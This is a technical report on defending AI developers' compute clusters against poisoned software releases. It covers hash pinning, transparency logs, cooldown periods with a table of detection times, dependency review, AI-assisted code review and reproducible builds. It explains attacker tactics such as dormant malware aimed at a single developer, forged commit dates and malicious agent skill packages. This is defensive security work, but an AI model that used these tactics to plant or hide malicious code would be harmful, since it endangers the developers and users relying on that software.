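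Users can check the log's contents without having to trust Google. The server hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single root hash remains, which it signs. To prove that an entry is in the log, the server sends the neighbouring hash at each level, and the installer recomputes the root from the entry and these hashes. A log with 33.5 million entries (2 to the power of 25) has 25 levels, so the proof consists of 25 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 800 bytes.

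A similar proof shows that today's log still contains yesterday's log unchanged. To show one customer a false digest, Google would have to keep a separate version of the log for that customer, with a different signed root. Anyone who compared the two roots would have proof of the deception.

The log also catches honest mistakes. In 2025, the maintainers of go-containerregistry deleted version 0.20.4 and recreated it with extra changes, as Rapaport and colleagues report. Users got a checksum error, and the project had to publish 0.20.5 and declare 0.20.4 unusable.

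This is useful for a developer that expects to be singled out, because an attacker who wants to poison a public Go package has to give everyone the same malicious version, so more people can discover it. The log doesn't show whether a version is harmless, and a release like LiteLLM 1.107.0 would have entered it like any other. A cluster without internet access can't query the log, so the developer has to check packages against it when making its internal copy.

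### What a pin cannot do

A developer who first added LiteLLM to a lockfile at noon UTC on 21 October would have recorded the digest of the malicious version. That version would then have passed every later digest check.

Programs that update pins can make the same mistake. To update a pinned action, a program such as Dependabot looks up the commit a tag points to and writes it into the configuration. If an attacker has moved the tag, the program replaces a good commit with a malicious one, and the proposed change looks like any other update. Schneider suggests checking that each pinned commit matches a real tag or branch in the vendor's repository, but this check would have passed during the Trivy attack because the tags did point to the malicious commits. It would be better to require that the commit belong to the project's main branch, where the attackers do not seem to have put theirs.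 This stricter check will produce false alarms because some legitimate projects release from other branches.

A pin also covers only the files it names, and some software downloads more code later. Many Python packages come as source code, which pip has to build. By default, pip runs the package's own build scripts, which can download anything. PyPA recommends an option that makes pip accept only ready-built packages.

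Other downloads happen when the program runs. Hugging Face's Transformers library can fetch Python code along with a model if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code. A digest for Transformers doesn't cover that code, so the user has to pin the model's repository to a commit separately. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another route, packages of instructions for AI agents that can include a script to download and run code from the internet. All of these downloads fail on a host that has no outside connection, which is one reason to combine pins with network isolation.

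The most common gap in pinning is transitive dependencies, which a project doesn't name itself but installs because other packages need them. In a simulation of 12 months of npm updates for a large sample of projects, He and colleagues compared exact versions with version ranges for direct dependencies. Exact versions gave little protection because most dependencies were transitive and still had ranges. For projects with 498 or more dependencies, exact versions slightly increased the risk, because npm can install several versions of one library side by side. If a project pins an old version while other packages need a newer one, npm installs both, each with its own dependencies, which gives an attacker more packages to target.

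Python allows only one version of a package in an environment, so the effect should not turn negative there, though He and colleagues expect the benefit to stay small. They do recommend that applications lock the whole set of dependencies with a lockfile, even though their study's title sounds like an argument against pinning in general. A cluster needs this kind of pin, and the AI developer has to make its own lockfile because a library cannot pass its lockfile on to the programs that use it.

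GitHub Actions have the same problem, because a pinned action can call another action by tag. Since August 2025, organisations have been able to make any workflow that uses an unpinned action fail (GitHub, 2025). Semgrep's *Speedrunning SHA pinning for GitHub Actions org-wide* describes this setting as hard to switch on across a large organisation and proposes a version that covers only the actions a workflow calls directly.

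### How many projects pin

Two recent counts for GitHub actions come from Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) and *Pin GitHub Actions* (2025). The table also includes He and colleagues' figure for the share of projects with a lockfile. Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2025) studied 7,668 Java, Python and C++ projects in *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* and also found widespread gaps in pinning by hash.

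| Count | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Datadog | Organisations that use GitHub Actions, up to January 2026 | 4% pin every public action by hash; 71% pin none |
| *Pin GitHub Actions* | The 10,000 most popular GitHub repositories, minus the 40% or so that use no actions, June 2025 | 3% pin all their actions |
| He and colleagues | GitHub repositories that use npm | 44% include a lockfile |

Lockfiles are probably so much more common because npm creates them automatically, while pinning to a commit requires someone to look up its identifier or install a tool that does. None of these samples covers the internal systems of AI developers. OpenAI's signing workflow relied on a mutable tag as late as March 2026, so we have no strong reason to assume that AI developers do much better than others.

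There is less data on how old pins become. Datadog found that the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version, up from 215 days a year earlier, but this includes unpinned dependencies. Services deployed less than once a month were further behind (295 days) than those deployed daily (172 days). An AI developer that rarely updates its cluster, because each update uses computing time, should expect a lag towards the longer end of this range.

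### Pins and known vulnerabilities

The usual objection to pinning is that it also keeps out security fixes. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) found contradictory advice on this in guides to building container images. Some recommend pinning the base image, which the rest of the image is built on, by tag or digest. Others recommend mutable tags so that fixes arrive automatically. He et al. confirm that projects with pinned dependencies are much more likely to contain known vulnerabilities if nobody keeps updating the pins.

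The objection is right about pins that nobody maintains, but a developer can update a pin as often as it likes and automate most of the updating. Programs such as Dependabot and Renovate look for new versions and propose changing the version number and digest in the lockfile. The developer's tests run on the proposal, and the hosts install the new version only after a person has reviewed and approved it. For an urgent fix, the pin adds only the time needed for the review, which can be an hour if someone is available.

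On the example cluster, pinning by hash means one decision sets the version for all 10,000 hosts. With a mutable tag, each host would pick up a new version the next time it pulled the tag, without anyone approving it.

Reviewing these proposals takes considerable work, though. A cluster with 300 packages that each publish one version a month would produce about ten proposals a day. He et al. mention notification fatigue as a known problem with these programs, and a tired reviewer may approve updates without checking them. Many teams let the program approve its own proposals once the tests pass. They then install new versions without human review, as they would with floating versions, though they have a better record of what they installed.

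## How long poisoned releases stay undetected, and how long to wait

The protection a cooldown gives depends on the detection time, which is how long it takes for a poisoned release to be publicly discovered after it is published. An operator who waits longer than that can read the warning before installing the release, and the repository has often removed the file by then.

### Fifteen detection times

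Where nobody published the moment of discovery, the table gives the time until removal as an upper limit.

| Poisoned release | Detection time | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | 11 minutes | Security researchers; the company Socket published an analysis the same day |
| TanStack, May 2026 | About 20 minutes | StepSecurity, with an automated scanner |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 27 minutes | An outside researcher |
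| Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026 | At most 31 minutes | Security companies; accounts differ on which |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 1 hour 19 minutes | A user whose code editor crashed |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 1 hour 45 minutes | Researchers who report malware to PyPI |
| Axios, March 2026 | At most 3 hours | Security companies that monitor npm |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | At most 12 hours | Users, one of whom saw that the package differed from its source |
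| PyTorch-nightly, December 2022 | 5 days | Unclear |
| 3CX, March 2023 | About two to four weeks | Security software on customers' computers |
| CCleaner, August 2017 | 34 days | Security software on customers' computers |
| xz, February 2024 | 34 days | An engineer who investigated slow logins |
| event-stream, 2018 | Nearly two months | A user who looked into an odd warning message |
| SolarWinds, March 2020 | 262 days | FireEye, while investigating its own break-in |
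| ASUS Live Update, June 2018 | About nine months | Kaspersky, with a new detection method in its antivirus products |

The 11-minute figure for Tensorlake, which makes software for running AI agents in isolated environments, comes from *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The time for TanStack comes from Patch Day Alert's *What 14 days of TeamPCP told us about registry defense in 2026* (2026). Help Net Security credits StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket with finding the Agent Framework compromise, while IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* credits a team called OpenSourceMalware. Several of these teams may have found it independently.

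PyPI reports that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine in the March attack on LiteLLM, compared with 40 to 46 minutes in other accounts. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. On PyPI's timeline, a mirror that copies new releases once a day would have had an 11% chance of picking up a malicious version, rather than 3%. The same attackers also compromised Telnyx, a library for phone and messaging services, and that malicious release stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

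CCleaner is a clean-up program for Windows. Its owner, Avast, found that about 2.27 million computers had received the backdoor and that the attackers had sent a further program to only 40 of them. ASUS Live Update came preinstalled on ASUS computers, and attackers distributed signed, malicious versions of it from June 2018. Kaspersky discovered them in January 2019 but did not disclose them publicly until 25 March. The detection time runs to March because an operator waiting for a warning would have heard nothing before then.

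3CX makes an application for office phone calls. Customers began reporting alerts from their security software on 22 March 2023, and the company at first suspected false alarms. CrowdStrike issued a public warning a week later. 3CX's list of affected versions also includes an older Mac release, which may have been out for longer than the table shows.

In the xz case, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than they should. The six slowest discoveries all began with an alert or unusual behavior on a machine already running the software.

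### The share still undetected after d days

Let S(d) be the share of poisoned releases that nobody has publicly discovered d days after publication:

S(d) = (number of releases with a detection time longer than d days) / (number of all releases)

S(d) is the chance that a poisoned release still gets through after the operator waits d days. This assumes that the next attack resembles past ones, and that either the operator checks for warnings at the end of the wait or the repository has removed the release by then.

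| Wait | All 15 releases | The 10 on PyPI or npm | The other 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 47% | 20% | 100% |
| 7 days | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| 30 days | 33% | 10% | 80% |
| 180 days | 13% | 0% | 40% |

Most of the benefit comes from waiting one day, which is enough to avoid eight of the fifteen poisoned releases. Waiting a week adds only PyTorch-nightly, and waiting a month adds only 3CX (or nothing, if its older Mac version counts).

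The last column contains software that customers get from the vendor or through an operating system: SolarWinds, CCleaner, ASUS, 3CX and xz. GPU drivers, firmware and system libraries reach a cluster in the same ways. A cooldown that works well for Python packages may therefore give much less protection for the software with the most control over the host.

The choice of victims may affect detection time more than the repository does, though. The slowest discovery on PyPI or npm was event-stream, whose malicious code worked only inside one Bitcoin wallet, Copay. In most of the cases found quickly, the attackers tried to steal credentials from anyone who installed the package.

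### How little ten cases prove

The best-known evidence for waiting comes from William Woodruff, a security engineer. Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, credits him with naming the practice. In November 2025, Woodruff looked at ten attacks on open-source software and found that eight had a window of less than a week. The blogger insanitybit (2025), who disagrees with Woodruff, quotes his finding in *on dependency cooldowns* that a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one. The exception was presumably the xz attack, which had a window of about five weeks.

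In Woodruff's count, eight of ten attacks had short windows, but with so few cases the true share could be very different from 80%. The usual exact method gives a 95% interval of 44% to 97%. If the true share were 44%, a sample of ten would contain eight or more such attacks 2.5% of the time, and if it were 97%, a sample of ten would contain eight or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The count is therefore consistent with a one-week wait that stops nearly all attacks and with one that misses more than half.

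The fifteen cases above don't give a more precise estimate. Six of them stayed hidden for more than a week, which gives an interval of 16% to 68% for the share of attacks that do. Both calculations also assume a random sample, but neither list was chosen at random. Woodruff chose recent and prominent attacks, and the table includes SolarWinds and ASUS because they are famous for having gone unnoticed.

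The more serious problem is that both lists contain only attacks that somebody discovered, and a larger sample would not fix this. If five more attacks from the period of Woodruff's count are still hidden, a week's wait would have stopped eight of fifteen, or 53%. Nobody can correct for hidden attacks properly without knowing how many there are, but leaving them out always makes waiting look more effective than it is.

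The bias is strongest for recent years. Every 2026 attack in the table was discovered within three hours, but if someone poisoned a release on 1 April 2026 and it stays hidden for as long as the SolarWinds backdoor did, the public won't hear about it until 19 December.

### Setting a cooldown

In pip, a seven-day cooldown takes two lines in the configuration file:

```
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P7D
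```

"P7D" is the standard notation for a period of seven days. With this setting, pip ignores every file that PyPI received within the last seven days and chooses the newest remaining version. PyPI suggests three days as an example.

Nesbitt has compared these settings across package managers. Five JavaScript tools introduced one within six months, from September 2025 to February 2026, and all three major Python installers now have one. The table lists those most relevant to an AI developer:

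| Tool | What it does | Cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| pip, uv | Install Python packages | Off unless the user sets one |
| npm | Installs JavaScript packages | Available since version 11.10.0 |
| Dependabot | Proposes updates to a project's dependencies | 3 days by default |
| Renovate | The same | 3 days for npm packages in its recommended settings |
| Snyk | The same, as part of a security product | 21 days, and users cannot change it |
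| VS Code | Updates extensions to the code editor | 2 hours, with none for publishers such as Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Conda | Installs Python and other scientific software | Under discussion; its alternative, Mamba, has one |

A two-hour delay can be too short even when someone reports the malware within that time, because the repository still has to act on the report. PyPI received the first report about the malicious Telnyx release 1 hour and 45 minutes after publication, but took almost two more hours to quarantine the package. An automatic installation two hours after publication would have fetched the malware.

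A cooldown also depends on an accurate release date. PyPI records the upload time itself, so a publisher cannot change it. For GitHub actions, Dependabot uses the date of the tagged commit, and whoever makes the commit can set that date. Nesbitt points out that a tag made 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown. An attacker who forges old dates, as the Trivy attackers did, could also pass it.

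Drivers and firmware usually arrive outside these tools, so the operator has to track the waiting time separately. Linux distributions have their own delay. Debian puts a new upload into a version called "unstable" and moves it to "testing" after 2 to 10 days, according to Nesbitt. The stable version gets updates through a separate process. The xz backdoor reached unstable and testing, but Freund found it before it got into a stable release.

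### How many projects wait

Few projects had chosen a cooldown by the spring of 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined the 1,462 active repositories that used Dependabot among the 10,000 most-starred on GitHub. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them (9%) set a cooldown. Adoption was fastest in March and April, around the time of the Axios attack, although the researchers do not claim that the attack caused it.

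A repository can use several package systems, such as npm and pip, and set a different delay for each, so Tanaka and colleagues counted each pairing of repository and package system separately. They found 251 pairings with a cooldown still in force at the end of the study, of which 244 set a general delay. These delays ranged from 2 to 42 days, and the most common was seven days, used in 157 of the 244 pairings (64.3%).

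This popularity is weak evidence that seven days is a good choice. The researchers could identify a motive for 92 of the 135 adoptions, and a warning from a security checker such as zizmor prompted 43 of those. By default, zizmor flags any cooldown shorter than seven days, according to Nesbitt. Many projects probably picked seven days to make the warning go away. Tanaka and colleagues say their results do not show that either seven days or Dependabot's later default of three is the best delay.

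None of the 135 repositories had permanently dropped its cooldown by the end of the study, and the few temporary removals were due to technical faults.

### If everyone waits

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that a cooldown works only because other people install new releases without waiting, and when some of them get hacked, everyone who waited is warned. He finds this morally dubious and thinks cooldowns would stop working if the whole ecosystem adopted them.

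Whether it would collapse depends on how people find poisoned releases. They can find one by reading its code, or by running it and noticing what it does. The detection time is whichever of these comes sooner:

detection time = the smaller of R and (e + s + t)

R is the time until a person or a scanner recognises the malicious code by examining the file. Detecting the malware by its effects takes e + s + t days, where e is the time until the first users install the release, s is how long the malware then lies dormant, and t is the time from when it becomes active until someone notices its effects. A general cooldown increases e but does not change R.

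Suppose users found the malicious PyTorch-nightly dependency by running it, which took five days. If they had all observed a three-day cooldown, they would have found it on day eight, and an operator who waited a week would have installed the malware. The operator's protection depends on how much longer it waits than other users. Dependabot's new default has reduced that margin by up to three days for discoveries that depend on Dependabot's users.

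The usual reply is that scanners find most of these attacks, and they run without a waiting period. Companies such as Socket and StepSecurity scan new packages for suspicious code as they appear. The table supports this reply for the recent attacks, since companies and researchers who monitor the repositories seem to have found at least five of the nine cases detected fastest. StepSecurity attributes the TanStack discovery to its automated analyser. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counts 404 malicious versions in that campaign, far more than a few people could have read in 20 minutes. StepSecurity also reports that the malicious TanStack packages had valid build records at SLSA Level 3, the level RAND asks for at SL4, so checking those records would not have revealed them.

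These companies sell scanners and have an interest in taking the credit, but the short times are hard to explain unless their scanners found the packages. If a warning comes 11 minutes after publication, a victim would have hardly any time to install the package, notice something wrong and trace the cause.

Users still found the March attack on LiteLLM and the one on Ultralytics. The slow cases were all discovered on machines in use. The xz attacker hid the malicious code in files that looked like compressed test data, and no scanner raised a public alarm in five weeks. The free-rider objection is therefore weak for crude attacks, which scanners catch anyway, but quite strong for sophisticated ones.

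For now, many people install new releases immediately. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March fetched whatever version was newest. A single AI developer that waits therefore does not measurably delay others in discovering an attack.

### If attackers wait too

Attackers can also adapt to cooldowns. Insanitybit argues that Woodruff's count reflects attacks made when most victims updated quickly, and that nobody can tell how attackers would behave if most waited. They could make their malware stay dormant for ten days. The SolarWinds backdoor waited up to two weeks before its first connection, and the one in 3CX waited at least a week. Neither group was trying to defeat cooldowns, which hardly existed then.

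In the formula, dormancy increases s. Dormancy defeats an operator who relies on other users to notice strange behavior, but it has little effect on a scanner that reads the code, because the harmful code is in the file from release. An attacker can get around the scanner by publishing a small program that downloads the harmful part later, as in the October attack on LiteLLM. A scanner can still flag the downloader, though short code that fetches a file looks much like many legitimate programs.

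Waiting is also risky for an attacker who has hijacked someone else's account, because the real maintainers may notice a release they didn't make, and the stolen password may stop working. A thief who wants as many credentials as possible is better off collecting them in the first hour. These risks should keep many criminals from waiting, but they wouldn't have deterred the xz attacker, who was a trusted maintainer and published the releases openly.

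Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that waiting provides time but no reason to trust the software. Sonatype sells a product that screens packages, but the point is correct. Seven days without a reported problem is considerable evidence that a package is safe when several companies scan it and thousands of people install it, but almost no evidence for a firmware file that only a few dozen customers download. Woodruff claims only that cooldowns stop most of the conspicuous attacks on large numbers of victims.

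### An attacker with one target

A seven-day wait would not have stopped any of the six slowest attacks in the table. Researchers have linked four of them (SolarWinds, CCleaner, ASUS and 3CX) to groups they associate with Russia, China or North Korea. State-backed attacks can also be discovered quickly. The North Korean group behind the Axios attack sent its backdoor to everyone who installed the package, and the attack was discovered within hours.

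The ASUS attackers were far more selective. Their malware checked the hardware address of each computer's network card against a built-in list of about 600, and downloaded a further program only if it found a match. Kaspersky estimated that the update reached around a million computers. The malware did nothing more on almost all of them, so their owners had nothing to notice.

An attacker who wants one developer's model weights could do the same with a Python package or a driver. The malicious code could check for the developer's internal domain name, or for a directory that exists only on its hosts, and do nothing anywhere else. Other users would never see an effect, so e + s + t would have no upper limit, and only someone who read the code could discover it. Waiting gives people more time to read the code, which helps somewhat for an open-source package and much less for a closed driver.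 If the attacker can send the malicious version only to this developer and a clean version to everybody else, nobody outside the developer will have the malicious code to read.

A waiting period also hinders such an attacker very little. The SolarWinds attackers spent months preparing, and a customer that installed every update seven days late would have delayed them by only a week.

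## Reviewing dependency changes before they enter a build

Reading the code is the only way to find an attack that stays dormant everywhere except at one AI developer. The developer can do this review itself before a new release enters any build, and doing it during the cooldown adds no further delay.

### What the reviewer compares

The reviewer unpacks the release the cluster already runs and the new one, then reads the differences between them (the diff). Both should be the files that customers download, because the vendor's source repository may not match them. For example, the xz attacker activated the backdoor through a build script that was only in the release archives, according to Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *CyberDual*.

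Most mismatches between a package release and its source repository are innocent. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) compared releases of the most downloaded packages with their repositories. In 34% of the PyPI updates, the release contained at least one file missing from the repository. Nearly half of these files were machine-generated headers for C and C++ code. Others were compiled libraries or files a maintainer had apparently included by accident.

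An operator who rejected every release with an extra file would lose a third of all Python updates. The researchers advise particular care when an update adds such files to a package that had none. That rule would have flagged LiteLLM 1.82.8, which added a startup file.

Developers can't read compiled code the way they read source code, so they have to rebuild the package from source and compare the result with the compiled files they received.

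### How cargo-vet works

Cargo-vet is a free tool that tracks reviews of crates, which are software packages written in the programming language Rust. According to the Linux news site LWN, the makers of the Firefox browser announced it because Firefox had come to depend on almost 400 outside crates and they had no systematic way to audit them.

According to Mozilla's *Cargo Vet*, the tool takes about five minutes to set up. It puts every crate the project already uses on a list of exemptions, which are crates in use without an audit. When a programmer later adds or updates a crate, an automatic check looks for an audit of the new version and rejects the change if there is none.

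Each audit certifies that a crate meets a stated criterion. Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines two:

- **safe-to-run:** People can compile, run and test the crate on a workstation without surprises, such as code that reads unrelated files, installs software or contacts untrusted addresses.
- **safe-to-deploy:** The crate also won't introduce a serious vulnerability into production software that handles untrusted input.

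The stricter criterion requires the auditor to understand every block marked "unsafe", where Rust's usual memory protections don't fully apply, and every use of powerful functions such as file access. Even this criterion doesn't require the auditor to check all of the crate's logic. Projects can add their own criteria. For instance, an AI developer could require that a package open no network connections and read only the files it is asked to read. Google's Fuchsia operating system has separate criteria for unsafe code and lets only specialist reviewers certify crates that contain it.

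An audit can cover a whole version or only the difference between two versions. If one person has audited version 1.2.3 and another has audited the change from 1.2.3 to 1.2.4, the tool accepts 1.2.4. This saves a great deal of reading, as an invented example in Mozilla's *Performing Audits* illustrates:

| Crate | What the reviewer has to read | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| foo | The change from 1.2 to 1.2.1 | 10 |
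| bar | The difference between 2.1.1 and 1.5 | 253 |
| baz | All of version 1.3, because the project has no audit of any version | 2,033 |

The drawback is that each audit relies on the ones before it. If the first reviewer of foo missed a backdoor, later reviewers who read only the changes will probably never see it.

A project can also import another organisation's audits. In the same example, importing Mozilla's audits reduces the code to review for baz from 2,033 lines to 17. Imports work well when projects use the same packages. Firefox, the Rust compiler and wasmtime each had between 310 and 406 dependencies, and all three shared 107.

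Importing an organisation's audits does not bring in the audits it has imported from others. Mozilla's *Importing Audits* describes this as a deliberate limit that keeps it clear who trusts whom. The importer still depends on the other organisation's reviewers and on the security of the repository where they record their audits. AI developers run much of the same software and could share audits, although a public list would reveal to attackers which packages and versions each developer uses.

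Exemptions weaken the check. It passes on the first day although nobody has read any of the code, and a project that keeps adding exemptions gets little protection. The tool also lets a project trust a publisher and accept all of that person's releases of a crate until a set date. A similar rule for Python would have let in LiteLLM 1.107.0, which came out through the project's real release pipeline.

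Cargo-vet only works for Rust, while most packages on an AI cluster are written in Python. Python is also harder to review this way because any package can read the memory of the program that loads it. In Rust, a reviewer can often tell that a small module with no unsafe code can do little damage, so they can safely skip more of the code.

### How much changed code anyone has reviewed

An AI developer might hope that vendors have already reviewed their own changes. Imtiaz and Williams checked for such reviews in the ten latest updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four repositories, using data from late 2021. They counted a change as reviewed if a second account had approved, merged or committed it.

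| Repository | Updates | Median changed lines | Fully reviewed | Not reviewed at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 5,861 | 77 | 24% | 30% |
| Crates.io (Rust) | 6,293 | 76 | 15% | 33% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 5,309 | 61 | 5% | 31% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 7,147 | 25 | 1% | 49% |
| All four | 24,610 | 51 | 11% | 37% |

The remaining updates were partly reviewed. Typically, maintainers checked outsiders' contributions but not their own, which doesn't protect against an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account. The npm figures may be too low, because many JavaScript packages contain converted code that the researchers couldn't trace to its source. For all four repositories, though, the definition of a review is so broad that it would have counted the release in the October attack on LiteLLM as reviewed, because the attacker approved it with a second stolen account.

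*Trusting code in the wild* (Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 285 Rust developers, and only 24% said they often review a dependency before adding or updating it. Respondents described reviewing every change as infeasible. When they did review, about half often considered the contributor's reputation, but an attacker can build a good reputation, as the xz attacker did over two years.

### How often reviewers find a planted flaw

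*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes an online experiment in which 150 people reviewed Java code with two planted flaws. One was an error message that leaked sensitive information, and the other was the use of MD5, a hash function long considered broken, to protect passwords. Most participants had at least three years of professional experience.

| Instructions | Found the leak | Found the weak hash |
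|---|---|---|
| Review the code (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems, with or without a checklist (117 people) | 46% | 62% |

Telling people to look for security problems made a very large difference, but the checklists had no measurable effect, even one written for these particular flaws. An AI developer should therefore explicitly ask for a security review, because an engineer who checks only whether an update works will probably miss flaws like these.

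Of the people who were looking for security problems, 54% still missed the leak. If reviewers' misses were independent, two reviewers would both miss it 29% of the time (0.54 × 0.54). The real figure is probably higher, because reviewers tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge. Several participants, for example, missed the weak hash because they didn't know MD5 was weak.

These were ordinary programming errors in a short exercise with volunteer participants. Malware that collects passwords should be easier to recognise than these errors, but a flaw that an expert designed to escape notice should be harder.

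### The labour for the example cluster

Suppose the example cluster uses 300 Python packages, each with one new version a month, and a typical update changes 77 lines, the PyPI median. A careful reviewer might read 200 lines an hour, though this speed is an assumption and not a measurement:

300 updates × 77 lines ÷ 200 lines per hour = about 116 hours a month

That is less than one full-time job. The review would take 231 hours at 100 lines an hour, or 58 hours at 400 lines an hour. Having a second person read every change would double these hours.

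The true workload is almost certainly higher, because the estimate uses the median update length, which the few very large updates barely affect. If the average update were ten times as long as the median, the work would come to 1,155 hours a month, or about seven full-time reviewers. New packages add more work because someone has to read them in full, which would take ten hours for a package the size of baz. The estimate also leaves out compiled files, drivers and the operating system.

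A company with 80,000 GPUs can afford even seven reviewers, especially since one review covers all 10,000 hosts. Finding people with the skill to do this work would be harder, as would keeping them attentive when nearly every update they read is harmless.

### Automated review

Software can do much of the initial review of dependency changes. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports two 37-day trials of a detector for malicious Python packages. In the first, the detector scanned 91,949 packages from PyPI. Each day, on average, it found 2.48 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, so slightly more than half of the packages it flagged were malicious.

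The second trial covered the 1,596 packages used by a large software company. The researchers made the detector much more sensitive, accepting false alarms on 10% of harmless packages, but it raised only 1.24 false alarms a day. At the same 10% rate, the example cluster, with ten updates a day, would have about one false alarm a day, which a person could easily check. Neither trial shows how many attacks the detector missed.

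Tests with planted flaws can measure how many flaws reviewers miss. Yang and colleagues found that three AI reviewers each caught between 85% and 91% of 1,088 exploitable flaws that AI attackers had hidden in open-source code, and that 28 flaws got past all three. A reviewer based on a second company's model caught about two thirds of the flaws that a reviewer based on Anthropic's Claude missed, a good reason to use models from more than one company. The AI reviewers caught a larger share of flaws than the human volunteers did, but the code and the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

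*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons also found that AI reviewers raised frequent false alarms and gave answers that changed from one run to the next. Because the answers can change, a single clean result from a model is weak evidence that an update is safe.

Security companies advertise very fast detection. The security startup Aisle says that in October it caught the malicious LiteLLM package 3 minutes and 14 seconds after publication, a company figure reported by the Czech news site Lupa.cz. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) claims that the company's tools blocked the March versions within seconds.

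If Aisle's figure is right, PyPI kept offering the package for another 101 minutes. Fast detection by one company protects only those who act on its result before installing anything. An AI developer that buys such a scanner should place it in front of its internal package store, so that no release enters until its scan finishes.

### Flaws that look like mistakes

Most of the malware in recent poisoned releases was easy to recognise once someone opened the package. Willison (2026) describes how the person who discovered the March attack on LiteLLM had Claude inspect a fresh download in an isolated container. Claude found a 34,628-byte startup file that launched a second, disguised program, something a library has no innocent reason to do.

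Honest programmers often forget length checks, so an attacker who left one out on purpose would be hard to tell apart from a careless contributor. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) reports that AI agents confirmed 284 separate bugs in 16 Rust crates, with 3 to 61 in each. In 225 of these cases, the program could do something the language leaves undefined, such as reading memory it shouldn't.

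A reviewer should reject an update with a dangerous flaw whether the flaw is deliberate or accidental, but the results above suggest that both people and machines will miss some of these flaws. An attacker who plants one also loses little if it is found, because the maintainers treat it as an ordinary bug and fix it, and the attacker can try again in a later release.

A planted flaw is harder to use than malware because the attacker has to send the program an input that triggers it. That is difficult on an isolated training host, unless the attacker can get the input into the training data. Hosts that answer users' requests are easier to reach because they process text and images from strangers. Reviewers should spend most of their time on the code that reads those inputs.

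The developer can also use fewer packages, which leaves less code where a flaw could go unnoticed. After the March attack, Nvidia's Jim Fan recommended lean, custom-built software over long chains of dependencies, according to The Decoder. If the example cluster went from 300 packages to 150, reading the changes would take 58 hours a month instead of 116, or two people could read every change in the original total of 116 hours. Some packages are easy to remove, such as programs for testing and editing code, which aren't needed in the container image that loads the weights.

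Replacing packages with the developer's own code is less clearly an improvement. The new code will have bugs too, and far fewer people will test it. Replacement makes sense for a package that does one simple thing, but an in-house compression or encryption library would probably be more dangerous than the one it replaced.

Coding agents may push the number of packages up again. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave agents programming tasks that never mentioned a dependency, and Claude Opus 5.5 added the expected one in 146 of 180 runs. The researchers' tool makes agents choose the newest release, the opposite of a cooldown. An AI developer that lets agents write code for the cluster should block any package they add until it has passed the same review as everything else.

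## Reproducible builds and independent rebuilding

Even if a reviewer approves every line of a package's source code, the cluster will still run an attacker's code if someone tampered with the build, as happened at SolarWinds. Other people can detect this by building the same source on their own machines and comparing the result with the vendor's file.

The comparison is easiest if every honest build produces the same bytes. In *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026) calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the vendor's files bit for bit.

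### How to rebuild a release

1. Find the exact source, identified by a commit or by the digest of a source archive.
2. Install the same versions of the compiler, libraries and other build tools. Debian's build servers record these versions for each package.
3. Recreate the environment, including the operating system, its settings and the name of the build folder.
4. Run the build on several machines with different administrators, so that one stolen password does not open all of them.
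5. Compare the digest of each result with that of the vendor's file.
6. If they differ, unpack both files and find out why. A free program called diffoscope lists the differences.

When an independent rebuild matches the vendor's file, it shows that the source and tools used produce that file. Mismatches usually have innocent causes, of which timestamps are by far the most common, followed by build paths, according to Levsen.

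| Cause | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes the current time into a program or archive | Set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a variable that makes build tools use a fixed date |
| Build paths | Debugging data includes the name of the build folder | Use the same folder everywhere, or have the compiler replace its name |
| File order | Two machines list the same files in a different order | Sort the list, with the same language settings on every machine |
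| Parallelism | The build divides its work by the number of processor cores, which can change the output | Fix the number of parallel jobs |
| Embedded signatures | The vendor signs part of the file with a secret key that rebuilders don't have | Keep the signature in a separate file, or remove it before comparing |

### Rates for Linux distributions

Levsen's service rebuilds the packages that Debian distributes, using the recorded versions of the build tools. In May 2026 it gave these rates for ordinary 64-bit PCs and servers:

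| Part of Debian | Reproduced |
|---|---|
| Next release, in development | 97.2% |
| Current stable release | 95.6% |
| Security updates for the stable release | 82.7% |

The lower rate for security updates is inconvenient because operators want to install these updates fastest. However, the rate is based on few packages, only 15 of which had failed.

Debian now generally keeps a new package out of its next release if the service cannot reproduce it, and it blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. The release team can grant exceptions. Operators can check their own machines with a small program that lists installed packages nobody has reproduced. In Levsen's example, it listed 60 of 2,268 installed packages.

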